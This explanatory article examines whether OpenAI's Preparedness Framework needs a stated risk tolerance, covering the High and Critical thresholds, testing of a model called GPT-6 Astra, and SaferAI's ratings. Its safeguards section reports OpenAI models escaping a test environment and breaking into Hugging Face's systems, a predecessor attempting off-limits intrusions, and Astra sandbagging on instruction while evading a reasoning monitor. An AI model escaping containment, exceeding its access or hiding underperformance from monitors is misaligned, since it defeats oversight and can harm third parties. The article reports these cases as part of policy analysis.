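# The objection that OpenAI's safety thresholds lack a stated risk tolerance

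## How OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds work

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when an AI model is capable enough to help cause a catastrophe, and what protections the model then needs. The current rules are in Version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced a trial version from December 2023 and drew on similar policies from Anthropic and Meta. In May 2026 the company added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

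The policy covers only severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, this means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability, which it calls Tracked Categories. Biological and chemical capability includes help with making weapons. Cybersecurity capability includes finding weaknesses in software and carrying out attacks. AI self-improvement is the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. An area qualifies if the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure it, and the harm was not possible with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI studies five further areas, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, but has set no thresholds for them.

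### What the two thresholds trigger

Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of Version 2, explains that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create unprecedented new routes. In biology, roughly, a High model could help a person with basic training make a known pathogen, and a Critical model could help an expert create a dangerous new one.

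High and Critical are capability thresholds, so they trigger a decision based on what a model can do, regardless of the estimated probability of a disaster. OpenAI considers risk when it sets them. For each category, it writes a threat model, which describes how the capability could lead to severe harm, and looks for the capability level at which the danger would rise meaningfully.

A model that reaches High must have security controls against theft during development and safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, though the requirements differ by category. A model with High capability in biology needs protection against misuse before outside release. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions, once its own staff use the model on a large scale. High capability in self-improvement requires only security controls.

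If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it has no plan to release the model. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be when it published Version 2. As a stopgap, the document requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability.

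OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, but continued training and tests that did. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads were still on hold and that the company would "evolve" the framework.

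### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's safety document for the release, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), rates it Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

The process starts with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations because it can run them on every new model. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Testers try to draw out as much ability as a determined attacker could, using the strongest settings and a version of the model that seldom refuses. OpenAI still treats any single round of results as a lower bound on the model's ability, since better techniques may later draw out more.

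To assess whether Astra had High capability in biology, OpenAI gave it four tests of laboratory knowledge and based the pass marks on how human experts performed. Because Astra refused many questions, OpenAI also calculated a second score that counted refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Source of the pass mark | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
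| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | About the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, 60 questions | Most common expert answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

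Astra passed three of the four tests on the adjusted scores, but only two on the raw scores. OpenAI suspected that the tests on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols had become too easy to distinguish between strong models. It decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, and said that laboratory studies with human participants might change that conclusion. The framework doesn't specify how many tests a model must pass to be classified as High.

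The pass marks for Critical capability in biology are less firmly grounded, because there is no group of ordinary experts whose performance at designing new pathogens could serve as a baseline. OpenAI used four prediction tasks, such as ranking how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. It set preliminary thresholds for three of the tasks through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged in each case that setting one was difficult. Astra fell short on all four tasks, and OpenAI concluded that the model was not Critical in biology.

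When automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI can order "deep dives", which can be attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies, or assessments by outside organisations. It needed them to assess Astra's cybersecurity capabilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, but OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different one and used that to break in.

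OpenAI's experts therefore had Astra try to attack a real browser and the core of a real operating system, both hardened against attack. The experts supervised for safety and were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra produced a working attack on the operating system in less than 12 hours. Irregular, a security company that tested the model independently, got a more mixed result. Its FrontierCyber suite tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges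 in the suite's "Elite" grade.

OpenAI compiles the automated results, and any observations that affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. Test scores alone don't settle the decision, because OpenAI also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

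Judgment first enters at this point, and with Astra it mattered and favored caution. The Critical threshold in cybersecurity depends on whether a model can attack hardened systems without human help, which OpenAI's experts had seen Astra do but Irregular had not. OpenAI's written account of the cyber tests gives no pass mark that would have settled whether Astra met the threshold. In early August, the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, stated that the company now believed the model met the threshold.

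### Deciding whether the safeguards are enough

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI lists the plausible ways it could lead to severe harm and matches each with safeguards. For each safeguard, it chooses how to measure effectiveness and sets a target level. OpenAI puts the results in a Safeguards Report, along with known limitations and an assessment of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

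OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause harm. A malicious user might use the model to attack a power grid or a financial network, or the model might do damage on its own initiative. The second possibility was no longer hypothetical, because in July 2026 OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI tried to prevent malicious use of Astra by training it to refuse harmful requests, adding automated filters, and at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published this result but did not say what refusal rate would have delayed the release.

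OpenAI relied on training to prevent unauthorised actions, and on monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. But OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read only this reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time on one set of questions. The monitor had caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time on the same set.

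The framework has no formula for weighing the better behaviour against the weaker monitoring, so this takes judgment. The Safety Advisory Group considers the model's capability level, the threat model, the evidence on safeguards, and the existing risk from other companies' models. It then also has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the group is confident that they do, it recommends deployment. Otherwise it can request more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

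The group only advises. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) makes the final decision, including any decision to accept residual risk, and can act without the group's participation. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Although the board has this formal power, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that neither the board nor the group would successfully oppose the company's leaders, so these checks would do little in practice.

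The group used the Safeguards Report in making its recommendation on Astra, and leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI has since described reviews at earlier stages too. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a company document of 18 November requires a safety review of both a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

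### The scoring rule of 2023

The trial version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), instead graded risk as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and once after them ("post-mitigation"). OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below. To get the post-mitigation score, OpenAI repeated the capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on, a method it abandoned in Version 2 as flawed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the change, on the grounds that safeguards usually hold when a tester simply asks a question and fail when an attacker tries harder. When OpenAI dropped the method, it also dropped the fixed score that a model had to meet before release.

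Risk-management researchers, especially the rating group SaferAI, object that OpenAI never states how much risk of severe harm it will accept, so outsiders have no standard for checking whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. They also object that the High and Critical thresholds are too close to catastrophe to be the points at which safeguards become mandatory.

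## What a risk tolerance is and why risk managers ask for one

A risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation will accept. Risk managers use "risk" to mean the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a full statement of tolerance specifies how severe the harm is, the highest acceptable probability of it and the period of time covered. A company could state, for example, that it will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its models help someone cause $500 million of damage. If it promises only to keep the risk of catastrophe low, two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether it has kept the promise.

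*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) allows two ways of writing a risk tolerance. The preferred way is to give numbers for both the harm and its probability. If the harm is hard to quantify, a developer can describe it in words but must still give a number for its probability. The paper's example is a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

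The number means little until its scope is clear. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) advise whoever sets a limit to decide which scenarios count, over what period and area, and what it means for a model to have caused a harm. A limit that covers more scenarios has to be higher to be equally strict. For example, American regulators of rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about as strict overall. A limit can apply to the total risk or only to the increase that AI causes. Koessler and her co-authors recommend stating any such increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

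The table sets a tolerance beside four things that people easily mistake for it. The examples are invented.

| Term | What it fixes | Example for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Severity definition | How bad an outcome must be to count | An attack that causes at least $500 million of damage |
| Risk tolerance | How much risk is acceptable | At most a 1% chance of such an attack per year |
| Risk threshold | The estimated risk at which someone must act | Above 0.5% per year, the board must approve the release |
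| Capability threshold | The ability at which someone must act | If the model can break into a well-defended network unaided, it needs safeguards |
| Safeguard target | How well the protections must work | Filters must stop 99% of attempts at misuse |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies how bad an outcome must be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study of twelve companies' policies, found it unclear what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues point out that the 2023 trial version of OpenAI's framework called its levels "risk thresholds", although it defined them by what a model can do.

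Koessler and her co-authors treat "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" as synonyms. The two are often the same number, but they can differ because an organisation may set several thresholds. Many industries use two. Only the upper one marks the risk tolerance, and an activity whose risk exceeds it may not go ahead. If the risk falls between the two, the company must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

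### Equal capability, unequal risk

Capability is only one part of risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts a dangerous sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to be completed, and how much harm results. For cyberattacks, the SaferAI team separately counts the attackers and the attempts each one makes.

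In an invented example, a model gives a competent attacker a 5% chance per attempt of shutting down a large company's network, which would cost $500 million. That 5% chance is the model's capability, and it stays the same throughout the example. In an ordinary release, one user in a million is a competent attacker who wants to do this, and each attacker tries twice a year. The company's safeguards stop some of the attempts.

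| Release | Users | Attackers | Attempts per year | Share stopped | Attempts that get through | Yearly chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 10 million | 10 | 20 | 90% | 2 | About 10% |
| Smaller release | 1 million | 1 | 2 | 90% | 0.2 | About 1% |
| Wide release, most attackers screened out | 10 million | 1 | 2 | 90% | 0.2 | About 1% |
| Wide release, stronger safeguards | 10 million | 10 | 20 | 99% | 0.2 | About 1% |

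In the wide release, two attempts a year get past the safeguards, and each has a 5% chance of success. That makes an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year, or $50 million in expected annual damage. Cutting the number of users, attackers or attempts that get through by a factor of ten lowers the expected damage to $5 million.

A capability test gives the same score in all four cases because the model is the same. A company with a risk tolerance of 2% per year could go ahead with every release except the first, while one with a tolerance of 15% could go ahead with all four.

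The calculation does not account for attacks that the same people would have managed without the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes these in its formula for the risk from novices who try to make a dangerous pathogen. The formula combines the expected number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds given the time spent on it, and the damage from a success. The risk attributed to the AI assistant is the result with the assistant and its safeguards, minus the result without the assistant.

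Real estimates are much messier. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine security experts supplied the estimates for one kind, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. For seven of the nine, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase, and none was consistently the main cause. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures yet. But if the pattern is even roughly right, testing whether a model can carry out an attack misses much of what makes it dangerous.

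### From a tolerance to a pause

Campos and colleagues want developers to turn a risk tolerance into rules that staff can apply from day to day. The developer starts with a numerical limit on total risk, which it can divide among areas such as biology and cyberattacks. It then builds a risk model, a set of step-by-step scenarios that lead from an AI capability to an actual harm, and experts estimate the probability of each step. A panel might decide, for example, which hacking tasks an AI would have to master before a criminal gang's chance of planting malware in a large American company rose by ten percentage points. The developer can then use those tasks as a test. Unlike most companies' test scores, the results would be tied to an estimate of real-world danger. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, stress that capability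 scores are an input to a risk model and not its result.

The risk model lets the developer set indicators in pairs. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk. It is usually a test score, but it can also come from outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of jailbreaks that succeed or the level of protection against theft. Each pair forms an if-then rule. In a fictional example from Campos and his co-authors, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, requires level 3 security on a scale of protection against theft. The rule is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

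Once a developer has fixed any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator, the risk model determines the third. In the invented example of a wide release, a tolerance of 1% per year and a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts require safeguards that stop 99% of them. If the next model succeeds in 10% of attempts, the safeguards must stop 99.5%. A company whose best safeguards stop only 99% then has to restrict access further. If that isn't enough to meet the control target, Campos and his co-authors say the company should pause development until it can. They expect the tolerance to constrain developers mostly through such pauses, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks and a developer has more control over how capable it makes its models.

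A company can do most of this work before the final training run. Campos and his co-authors recommend that timing partly because a company that waits until just before a release will be under commercial pressure to compromise. They concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a given control target keeps risk below the tolerance.

OpenAI's framework has counterparts to the later steps. A test score that suggests High capability works like a key risk indicator, the targets in a Safeguards Report work like key control indicators, and the rule for Critical models includes a halt. But the framework doesn't start with a probability that could be used to work out how demanding the safeguard targets should be.

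### The argument in three premises and a conclusion

SaferAI's papers and the work of Koessler and her co-authors contain the parts of the objection, which fit together like this:

1. Every deployment accepts some residual risk.
2. If the developer states no limit, its choice of safeguards sets one silently.
3. Nobody can then check whether the thresholds and safeguards are strict enough, or see standards weaken.
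4. So a developer of dangerous systems should state the limit.

Hardly anyone disputes that deployment carries residual risk. Koessler and colleagues write that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they decide whether to train or release a model. For instance, a company might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for accepting residual risk, and Astra was released even though it failed to refuse some jailbreaks in testing.

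People dispute how much of the risk belongs to the developer. One objection is that AI models are like electricity, which has countless uses that its suppliers can't foresee or take responsibility for. Koessler and her co-authors accept the concern, but reply that it is a reason to specify which harms count. They think limits suit AI companies best where a single event could do great harm and no other business is involved between the model and the harm.

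Campos and colleagues claim that safeguards implicitly set a risk limit, which follows from how their three quantities are related. In the invented example of a wide release, a company whose safeguards stop 90% of attempts has accepted about a 10% chance per year of a successful attack, even if nobody there has calculated it. But a release shows only how much risk the company accepted that time. A company that went ahead at 1% might also have gone ahead at 5%. Outsiders can therefore infer at most a lower bound on its tolerance, and only if they can estimate the risk at all. This makes the objection somewhat stronger, because even a complete record of past releases would not show where the company would stop.

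OpenAI's defenders could answer that the company has stated a limit in words, since it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A company can also decide which risks to accept by a rule that sets no maximum. Koessler and her co-authors mention several such rules, including reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, using the best available technology, or getting the consent of the people affected.

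Murray and colleagues argue in the cyberattack study that a company that doesn't measure risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it, or show that they are strict enough. Suppose two reviewers disagree about whether Astra was safe enough to release. They may disagree about how likely a disaster is, which is a question of evidence. Or they may both put the chance at 1% per year but disagree about whether that is acceptable, which more testing can't settle. Without risk estimates and a stated limit, they may never find out which disagreement they are having.

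Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance helps outsiders see when a company weakens its policy, because it gives them a fixed point to measure changes against. They compared successive versions of two companies' policies. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024, and later replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates". It also began to allow comparisons with competitors' risk when deciding on deployment. xAI dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards, and changed "would" to "may" throughout. Its draft policy had included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final policy without the capability thresholds.

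These cases support a weaker claim than the premise makes. Outsiders noticed the changes by comparing the texts, but they couldn't tell whether the companies had begun to accept more risk. Stelling and her co-authors warn that a company may tighten its practice while its wording gets vaguer, or may have learned that an old commitment was badly judged. A published explanation can help outsiders interpret a change, even without a number. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally and gave its reasons at length.

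A standard can also weaken while its wording stays the same. Many developers judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that if the baseline moves, total risk can climb without anyone detecting it. Suppose every company accepts a release if it adds at most half a percentage point to the yearly chance of catastrophe, compared with the models already available. After ten such releases, the chance could be five points higher, even though every company had kept its own rule. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe, which prevents this buildup.

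OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from competitors' models, so the concern applies to OpenAI too. But a stated tolerance would not automatically remove it. Where AI adds to an existing danger such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on the increase, which lets total risk rise gradually unless someone also holds the baseline constant. They also warn that a company that has to stay under a limit has a reason to produce low estimates, and that uncertain methods make this easier. Whether a number would make OpenAI easier to hold to account therefore depends on who checks the estimates and how reliable those estimates are.

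The conclusion depends on both the difficulty of checking and a value judgment, roughly that people who bear a risk are entitled to know how much of it someone else has decided they should bear. Koessler and her co-authors add the practical reason that a company that fixes its limit in advance can't respond to an inconvenient estimate by deciding that the risk was acceptable all along.

None of these researchers thinks a company is the ideal body to set the limit. Regulators set it in aviation and nuclear power, and Campos and colleagues want the same for AI, through a democratic process. Until then, they ask developers to set their own limits and consult the public. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limit to policymakers. They sketch a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and a regulator compares the results with a limit set in advance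 before certifying a system for deployment.

The researchers disagree more about how binding the number should be. Campos and his co-authors say a developer that can't meet the control target has to stop. Koessler and her co-authors think estimates are still too unreliable for that. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Under their approach, OpenAI could keep using High and Critical as its triggers, but it would first have to define how much risk it accepts and use that figure to help set the two levels.

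## How SaferAI scored OpenAI on risk tolerance

SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management, first rated AI companies on it in October 2024. It graded them out of 5, reserved "strong" for grades above 4, and rated OpenAI "weak". SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which explains that first system, lists deficiencies in the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, starting with the lack of a defined risk tolerance. OpenAI was still using the trial version of its framework at the time, so the complaint is older than Version 2.

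SaferAI rated companies again in July 2025, this time in percentages. OpenAI scored 33%, behind Anthropic (35%) and ahead of Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). It rated no company above "weak". In a study of twelve companies, published in December 2025 and since revised, Stelling and colleagues also gave OpenAI 33%, one point below Anthropic and well above the median of 18%. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), SaferAI updated its online ratings again in July 2026, so they may now differ from the figures in the study.

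### How the scoring works

For its first ratings, SaferAI considered everything companies had published, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues read only the safety frameworks. They argue that a framework commits a company to future conduct, while a system card may only record what the company did once. Counting every publication would also favour large companies, which publish more.

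The team derived the study's 65 criteria from the risk-management framework of Campos et al. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Risk tolerance belongs to analysis and evaluation. A company could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. The team gave 10% to a company that barely acknowledged a practice, and 50% to one that described it in some detail but left important gaps. A firm promise ("we will") earned more than a discretionary one ("we may"). The team then averaged the scores, weighting each criterion by how important they judged it to be.

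One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, along with quotations from the companies' policies and advice on how to improve. Readers who disagree with a score can check the reasoning behind it and recalculate the total.

Because the team gave partial credit, a company could earn marks for risk tolerance without stating one. OpenAI did.

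### Where the 16% comes from

SaferAI gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance. Three equally weighted criteria about defining the tolerance make up 80% of the marks, and two criteria about the process of choosing it make up the other 20%.

| What a company had to do | Weight | OpenAI's score | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a tolerance for every risk, at least in words | 26.7% | 50% | 13.3 |
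| Include a probability in each tolerance | 26.7% | 10% | 2.7 |
| Give numbers for both severity and probability | 26.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Consult the public or regulators about the tolerance | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Justify any departure from other industries' norms | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 16 |

Stelling and colleagues gave the 50% mainly for scenarios that OpenAI describes alongside its Critical thresholds. In biology, for example, OpenAI warns that a model could spread the ability to create a new threat as severe as pathogens in the US government's most dangerous class, and that this "could cause millions of deaths". The SaferAI team took these passages to imply that OpenAI finds such outcomes unacceptable. They also gave some credit for OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

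SaferAI gave OpenAI 10% on the next criterion for the same definition, because it took the definition's rough figures for deaths and damage as a sign that OpenAI was aware of the need to quantify. It gave OpenAI no credit for a fully numerical tolerance, because the definition doesn't include a probability.

OpenAI also scored zero for how it set its risk tolerance. SaferAI found no evidence that OpenAI had asked the public or regulators what level of risk would be acceptable, or had compared its approach with the norms of other industries. A company that accepts more risk than the nuclear or aviation industry could still meet the criterion on industry norms by explaining, in a cost-benefit analysis, why the benefits outweigh the extra risk.

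The team mainly asked OpenAI to state a risk tolerance for each area, separate from its capability thresholds. They also wanted OpenAI to specify how many thousands of deaths count as severe harm and to link that definition explicitly to the High and Critical thresholds.

SaferAI accepts a single tolerance that covers every risk area, so OpenAI could satisfy the first three criteria with one sentence stating a severity and a yearly probability. Satisfying them would raise its tolerance score from 16% to 80%, even if it consulted nobody.

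### From 16% to 28%

Setting a tolerance counts for 35% of the marks in risk analysis and evaluation, and OpenAI scored 16% on it. The other 65% covers the steps that should put a tolerance into practice, on which OpenAI scored 34%. Its weighted average is 28%, the highest of the twelve companies in this area.

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a scoring sheet from July 2025 that doesn't name the scorers, gives earlier scores on the same criteria. The table shows both sets of scores.

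| Part of risk analysis and evaluation | Weight | July 2025 sheet | Twelve-company study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a risk tolerance | 35% | 16% | 16% |
| Key risk indicators | 19.5% | 51% | 33% |
| Key control indicators | 19.5% | 45% | 32% |
| Showing that safeguards keep risk below the tolerance | 13% | 50% | 25% |
| Halting development if safeguards fall short | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| Total | 100% | 34% | 28% |

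Stelling and colleagues treated the High and Critical thresholds as key risk indicators. They gave OpenAI 50% for describing them in words, a score that only Anthropic and Meta matched, and 25% for quantifying them, largely because of its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model would cross that threshold if it made a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. They advised OpenAI to tie each threshold directly to the tests it runs. OpenAI got 0% for tracking dangers outside the company, such as criminals' growing use of AI.

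OpenAI scored 75% on safeguards against misuse, the highest of any company in the study, for specifying three ways to show that such safeguards are good enough: the model resists attempts to extract dangerous help, monitors catch people who succeed, or only trustworthy users have access. It also led on safeguards against misaligned models, with 50%. It tied with Naver, a South Korean internet company, for the lowest score on protection against theft, 10%. OpenAI lists many security practices but doesn't define how much security is sufficient.

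None of OpenAI's safeguard targets has a number. SaferAI suggested figures such as a 1% limit on the share of jailbreaks that succeed. OpenAI came closest when it wrote that monitors should detect harmful behaviour with "a high recall rate", meaning that they should miss few cases, and SaferAI gave it 10% for this.

The missing risk tolerance also affects OpenAI's score for showing that its safeguards keep risk below that tolerance. To meet this criterion, a company must explain in advance why a given level of protection would be enough for each level of capability. OpenAI got 25% because it requires reports on both capabilities and safeguards, and uses threat models to judge whether the safeguards suffice. SaferAI wanted to know what criteria the Safety Advisory Group would use to make that judgment. It also objected that OpenAI may take other companies' safeguards into account.

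The lack of a stated tolerance, however, lowers OpenAI's overall rating only slightly, because tolerance accounts for less than 9% of the total. If OpenAI published a complete numerical tolerance and changed nothing else, its score for risk analysis would rise from 28% to about 50%, but its overall score would rise only from 33% to about 39%. Anthropic came first overall despite scoring 7% for tolerance. The overall ranking therefore doesn't reliably show which companies have said how much risk they will accept.

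### How the other companies compare

All twelve companies scored below 25% for setting a risk tolerance, with a median of 7%. None states what probability of a serious harm it would accept, so all got 0% for a fully numerical tolerance.

| Company | Tolerance in words | Partly numerical tolerance | Setting a tolerance, total | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 22% | 27% |
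| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 16% | 28% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 13% | 21% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 9% | 14% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 7% | 21% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 3% | 7% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 3% | 5% |

Meta came first because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. It got 10% on the partly numerical criterion for saying it hoped its policy would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. OpenAI scored lower even though it gives a rough size for severe harm, while Meta describes its outcomes qualitatively.

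xAI puts a figure on misuse: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It sets no tolerance for losing control of its models. Anthropic's tolerance was only implicit in its capability levels, according to Stelling and colleagues, who scored the version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term, and explicitly declines to set criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment because its thresholds there are exploratory. It was also the only company to get any credit for the process of choosing a tolerance: 10% on one criterion, for drawing on outside research and industry forums.

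SaferAI's complaint therefore applies to the whole industry. OpenAI is among the companies that come closest to stating a risk tolerance, but that doesn't answer the complaint, since even Meta leaves out the probability.

### Weaknesses in the scoring

A score for a published policy is weak evidence of what a company does in private. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may manage risk better than it discloses, or worse than it promises. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing its test results but then released Grok 4 without a system card. Rankings also depend on which evidence raters count. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, looked at a broader range of practices and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind.

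The 16% score doesn't rule out the possibility that OpenAI has an internal limit it has never published. But a secret limit would not help outsiders hold OpenAI accountable, so this possibility only slightly weakens the part of the objection that concerns accountability.

Scoring also involves judgment, and one step on the scale can change how companies rank. xAI's figure of 100 deaths is more precise than OpenAI's "thousands", yet OpenAI got 10% for a partly numerical tolerance and xAI got 0%. This may be because xAI's figure covers only misuse, while the criterion applies to all risks. If xAI had also got 10%, it would have tied with OpenAI at 16%.

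OpenAI's two sets of scores are a better test of how much the scoring depends on judgment, because its framework did not change between them. Its scores for describing capability thresholds in words and for safeguards against misaligned models both fell from 90% to 50%, while its score for halting development doubled. Stricter criteria may explain some of the drops, since several that had applied to "most" risks in July 2025 applied to "all" risks in the later study. But OpenAI's scores on all five risk tolerance criteria stayed the same. The exact figure of 28% deserves little trust, but OpenAI states a severity and no probability regardless of who does the scoring.

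SaferAI is also scoring companies against a standard it wrote. Its founder, Siméon Campos, led the work on the framework behind the criteria and co-authored the study. The team describes the standard as aspirational and expects young companies in a young industry to fall short. It also discloses that SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its policy. G42 came third overall with 24%, though its 7% for tolerance suggests that it gained no advantage there.

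Companies earn marks under the criteria for having a commitment, whether or not it is a good one. A company that announced it would accept a 50% chance of catastrophe every year would score far higher on tolerance than OpenAI. It would lose marks only on the criterion about other industries' norms, which is worth a tenth of the marks. OpenAI could improve its score by stating a numerical tolerance so high that it never constrained a release.

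A more serious doubt is whether anyone could do well on these criteria yet. Stelling and her co-authors calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 75% for governance, but only 39% for risk analysis and 23% for tolerance. They suggest that companies could improve their governance by adopting methods that banks and the nuclear industry have used for decades, whereas good methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may not exist.

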